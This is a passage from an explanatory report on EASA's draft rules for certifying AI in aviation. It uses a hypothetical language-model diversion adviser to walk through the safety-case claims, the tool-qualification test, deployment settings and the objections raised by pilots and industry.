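As designed, the adviser is at Level 1B. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. If he is right, developers should concentrate on advisory systems for now.

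The levels are based only on a system's authority. A Level 2A system that adjusts the cabin lights has more authority than a Level 1B adviser, but only the adviser could contribute to an accident, for example by recommending a runway 200 m too short. EASA therefore also considers how serious a failure would be. It told Halldale that the NPA initially limits how critical AI systems can be, so an adviser could be too critical to approve even though the captain makes every decision.

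The formal level can also understate the software's influence. An adviser that displayed only Birch, and not Cedar, would still be at Level 1B, even though it would leave the captain little to decide.

### What the developer would have to show

mefby describes a first step that applies to every system: the developer defines what the AI does, then assesses safety, security and ethics. The amount of further work depends on the system's level and criticality.

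**Data and learning.** EASA asks for evidence about the data in place of traceable code. The developer states the operating domain, then shows that the training and test data represent it and that the test data are independent of the rest. EASA told Halldale that the model may not keep learning in service. Any retraining has to happen offline and go through a documented change process.

**Explainability.** EASA distinguishes the explanation a pilot needs during a flight from the technical detail that engineers and accident investigators need afterwards. For the adviser, the pilot's explanation might be the label "landing distance with slats working". The technical detail would include the full prompt, the retrieved passages and the model version.

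In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Issue 02 has separate objectives for managing errors and failures. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list loss of skill among the risks to assess, which is sensible because a captain who rarely compares airports without help may get worse at it.

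To monitor the system in service, the operator would have to define measurable indicators, watch them for deviations and keep records that investigators can follow. EASA lists drifting data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour as things to watch for. A report published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, similarly argues that certification has to become continuous.

According to mefby, under Issue 03 a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, with less demanding checks. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case.

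Suppose crews choose an unacceptable airport in 8% of simulated diversions without the adviser and in 4% with it. The developer could ask for the reduction if wrong advice counts as hazardous, but probably not if it counts as catastrophic. The four-point improvement could also hide errors that the adviser causes. The net figure would be the same if the adviser prevented six bad choices in every hundred diversions and caused two that crews would not otherwise have made, so reviewers should see both numbers.

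### When a tool needs no qualification

Airlines, manufacturers and maintenance companies that hold a regulator's approval use a lot of software that never becomes part of an aircraft. EASA proposes that an AI tool of this kind may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it can be relied on, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle comes from a conference paper and is not yet a rule. EASA is working on AI tools separately from the NPA.

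The test works well for outputs that are easier to check than to produce. An agent might spend a minute finding a route around a line of storms, and ordinary planning software could then check the fuel, airspace and alternate airports in seconds. The software couldn't tell whether a cheaper route existed, but missing one wouldn't make the flight less safe.

Omissions are harder to detect. Suppose an agent reads 60 notices for a flight and gives the dispatcher the five it considers relevant. The dispatcher can check those five against the originals, but this won't reveal that the agent left out a sixth, which closes the runway at the alternate airport. To catch the omission, the dispatcher would have to read all 60, and then the agent would save hardly any time. An airline could use ordinary software to pick out every notice with a runway-closure code, but it would still rely on the agent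 for hazards that have no standard code.

The check must also be independent. A second language model might not be independent, and neither might a dispatcher who has already read the recommendation. An airline that wants to avoid qualification should therefore have dispatchers record their own decision before they see the recommendation.

Dispatchers can come to rely more on a tool without any change to the software. A dispatcher may check every output in March but only one in ten by September. Under EASA's test, the airline would then be relying on an unqualified tool, even though its written procedure still required full checks.

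### A safety case for the diversion adviser

EASA has not published a list of claims for a system like the diversion adviser. The table applies the themes of the draft rules to the adviser, using the error budget of 1% dangerous answers and a crew that misses one in ten of them. The last column is an assessment of whether a developer could follow a method that regulators already recognise.

| Claim | Main evidence | Recognised method? |
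|---|---|---|
| 1. The operating domain is stated, and the adviser stays inside it | List of aircraft, failures and airports, enforced by code | Partly |
| 2. The severity of wrong advice is correctly classed | Aircraft safety assessment | Yes |
| 3. The runway, fuel and other ordinary code is correct | Traced requirements and tests | Yes |
| 4. Manuals and weather data are correct, current and secure | Version control, timestamps, security assessment | Yes |
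| 5. The search finds the passage that applies | Tests with reworded questions and expired documents | No |
| 6. The model learned from suitable data | Records of the training data | Not for a bought language model |
| 7. At most 1% of demands get a dangerous answer | At least 300 representative cases without one | Partly |
| 8. The adviser hands over when it should | Tests of each trigger, with close variants | Partly |
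| 9. The captain can understand and check the advice | Simulator trials with ordinary crews | Partly |
| 10. Crews miss no more than one dangerous answer in ten | Trial with planted errors | No |
| 11. Performance stays acceptable after changes | Monitoring, regression tests, change control | Partly |

Claim 1 is hard to support for a system that reads text, even though it looks like paperwork. A developer can describe the domain of a runway-detecting camera by distance, angle, light and visibility. The adviser's domain can include a list of failures, but it also has to cover everything a captain might type. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (German Aerospace Center, 2026) finds that, even for simpler systems, EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the operation into evidence about the model.

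A developer that bought its language model will probably fail to establish claim 6, because the supplier may not disclose the training data and nobody collected those data to represent diversions. The developer would have to compensate with performance tests, which Issue 03 reportedly allows. It would then rely more on claim 7, for which the statistics are standard but the choice of cases and the experts' marking are not.

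The unsolved part of claim 8 is the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. *AviationLMM* (2026), a proposal for a large aviation model, lists calibrated uncertainty, answers linked to evidence, and the option to refer questions to a person as future research.

Claim 10 affects the numbers most. If the regulator gives no credit for crews catching errors, claim 7 needs about 3,000 clean cases instead of 300. Planning for 3,000 may be better, because a developer can run that many with enough time and money but can't make a regulator accept a miss rate.

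The developer could also limit the model to putting results into words, and use ordinary code to calculate the margins, apply the rules and list the airports. Claim 7 would then depend mostly on code that engineers can trace, plus a check that the wording matches the numbers. EASA observes in Issue 02 that high safety standards are already pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods. But the adviser would lose some of its ability to interpret an unusual notice or combination of failures, which is a main reason for using a language model.

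Recognised methods are strongest for tasks unlike the adviser's. Most of the examples in Waller's slides involve identifying something in an image, such as a runway, another aircraft or debris. Testers can check such an output against what was really there, but they can't check a choice between Birch and Cedar that way.

### Avionics, tablet and dispatch desk

The same adviser would face different requirements in each of the places where it could run.

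If the adviser were part of the aircraft's certified equipment, the manufacturer would need approval under the airworthiness rules, which don't yet cover learned systems properly. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* concludes that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning. It proposes a special condition, which is an extra requirement written for a novel feature. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify an AI traffic-detection system in early 2026. Detecting traffic is a much narrower task than advising on a diversion.

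If the adviser ran on a tablet, it would come under the rules for air operations, and the airline would be responsible for how crews use it. Current EU rules restrict tablet applications to those whose malfunction or misuse would have no more than a minor effect on safety. Advice to land on a runway that is too short could have a much worse effect. The developer would therefore have to show that the runway checker and the crew's own calculation reliably stop such advice, or limit the tablet version to displaying information.

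EASA's tool test would be the natural starting point at the dispatch desk, because the dispatcher can check the calculations with planning software and often has enough time to check the rest. An airline could begin with outputs it verifies in full, gather evidence through shadow use and a limited trial, and seek qualification only when it wants to rely on the agent. This route has the fewest obstacles, although the second NPA could change it.

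### The joint standard, the United States and China

Regulators usually leave detailed methods to industry standards. A joint committee of SAE, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, is writing one, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for machine learning in aviation. The committee published a statement of concerns in 2021. As of June 2026, it planned to publish the standard at the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). EASA expects such standards to add detail to its guidance on how to comply. If ARP6983 doesn't cover bought language models, claim 6 will remain open.

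The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stay fixed after training from systems that continue to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. Both ideas are compatible with the NPA, so freezing the model and starting with modest advice is probably a sound approach in both Europe and the US. But the roadmap is only a plan and doesn't set requirements that an applicant can meet.

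China's aviation regulator issued opinions on AI in civil aviation in December 2025, with goals for 2027. Such goals can speed up adoption, but they don't give developers a method for establishing any of the claims in the table.

### Objections from pilots and industry

IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants regulators to certify AI to the same standard as other aircraft systems, and wants crews to be able to override it. It set out its views in a joint paper with the European Cockpit Association (ECA). *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) describes their message as uncompromising on human control. The ECA told Halldale that regulators should avoid any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position would rule out much of Level 2 as well as Level 3.

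"The same standard" could mean the same level of safety or the same method of proof. EASA agrees with the first, since it insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations, but no large learned model could pass the second. The ECA seems to want both. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision, and current language models probably fall into that group. EASA's alternative, as mefby describes it, is to accept that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system and to keep the uncertainty within stated limits. The pilots' objection is strongest where the developer can't state those limits, as in claims 1 and 6.

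Being able to override the adviser is necessary but gives limited protection. All the pilots who accepted Hanover in the diversion experiment were free to go elsewhere. An override helps only if the captain notices a problem while another airport is still within reach.

The ECA also wants airlines to get pilots' collective consent before using data the pilots generate, and not to use that data for commercial gain. This could affect validation, because historical replays and shadow trials depend on records of what crews decided. A developer who needs those records should probably negotiate with the pilots' union before the trial begins.

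Industry's concerns are mainly about cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports worries that compliance could require significant investment and slow development. These worries are too general to judge, but the cost is real, since experts would need about 1,500 hours to mark 3,000 test cases. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment for the rules, so companies have good reason to ask for a fuller one. The case for relief from the requirements is strongest at the dispatch desk, where full independent checks can replace qualification, and much weaker for an adviser whose errors a crew would have to catch during an emergency.
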